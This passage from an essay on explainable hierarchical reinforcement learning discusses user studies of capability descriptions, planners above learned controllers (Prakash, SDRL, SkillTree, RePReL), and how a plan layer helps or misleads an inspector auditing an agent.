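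After excluding low-quality responses, Verma and colleagues analysed the answers of 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. The capability group was faster on all five questions, and each difference was statistically significant. It also got more answers right, but the reported significance tests cover only the times.

This is modest evidence that the right level of description helps. Part of the gain in speed may come from the answer options, since a few capabilities are quicker to read than a long string of keystrokes. Keystrokes are also a weak baseline. More importantly for an inspector, the study measured whether people could use the descriptions to work out a route, not whether they would notice an incorrect description.

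Prakash and colleagues call their framework very interpretable but leave tests with human subjects to future work, and Lyu and colleagues didn't test SDRL on readers either. A more useful study for an inspector would include some faulty controllers, such as one that drives to red paint. One group would see the plan and the log, and another would see only video of the agent. Both would predict where the agent would end up from new start states. If the first group predicted better than the second for sound controllers but worse for faulty ones, the plan would be making people trust the agent too much.

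### What the planner adds to an audit

There is still little research on planners above learned policies. In a survey of more than 250 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, with a 2024 cutoff, Saulières lists 20 works on hierarchical policies. Twelve of these focus on interpretability, and three of those twelve combine a planner with learned policies. He notes that researchers originally developed hierarchical learning to improve performance, not to explain what an agent does.

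Prakash and colleagues make a good practical case for the design. A person can read the plan before the arm moves, and can add subgoals, reorder them, or take some over. With four blocks on the desk, the plan has eight steps, and someone could clear the red block while the robot handles the green one. Their system completed 90% to 100% of episodes on eight tasks. A single policy with the same symbols but no planner completed 80% on one task and 30% or less on the others.

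These results show that dividing up the task helped the robot learn, but they don't measure whether anyone understood the robot better. A sceptic of plan layers could also point out that all the evidence in an audit comes from running the controllers. QACE and PCML obtain operators without access to a planner. A readable name may even make the audit worse, because an inspector who reads "pickup" is likely to test aims that involve passengers and may never think to test any that involve paint.

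A readable top level can also leave the inspector to work out what the lower level does. *SkillTree*, by Wen, Li and colleagues, puts a decision tree above a set of skills learned from recorded robot movements. The tree picks a new skill at fixed intervals, and Wen and colleagues present this as a skill-level explanation. But each skill is a numbered entry in a table of learned vectors. An inspector can follow the tree's conditions to skill 7, but she has to run that skill from many start states to find out what it does.

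The sceptic is right about where the evidence comes from, but a good plan layer makes it much easier to collect. The operators are claims written down before the tests, so the inspector doesn't have to start by discovering what the agent can do. She can change a command without touching the network. If one controller fails, she can remove its operator and have the planner look for another way. The plan layer saves the most work when controllers have small inputs, as with RePReL's pickup controller, which has 100 possible start states. SDRL's controllers read the whole screen, so they still have far too many start states to test.
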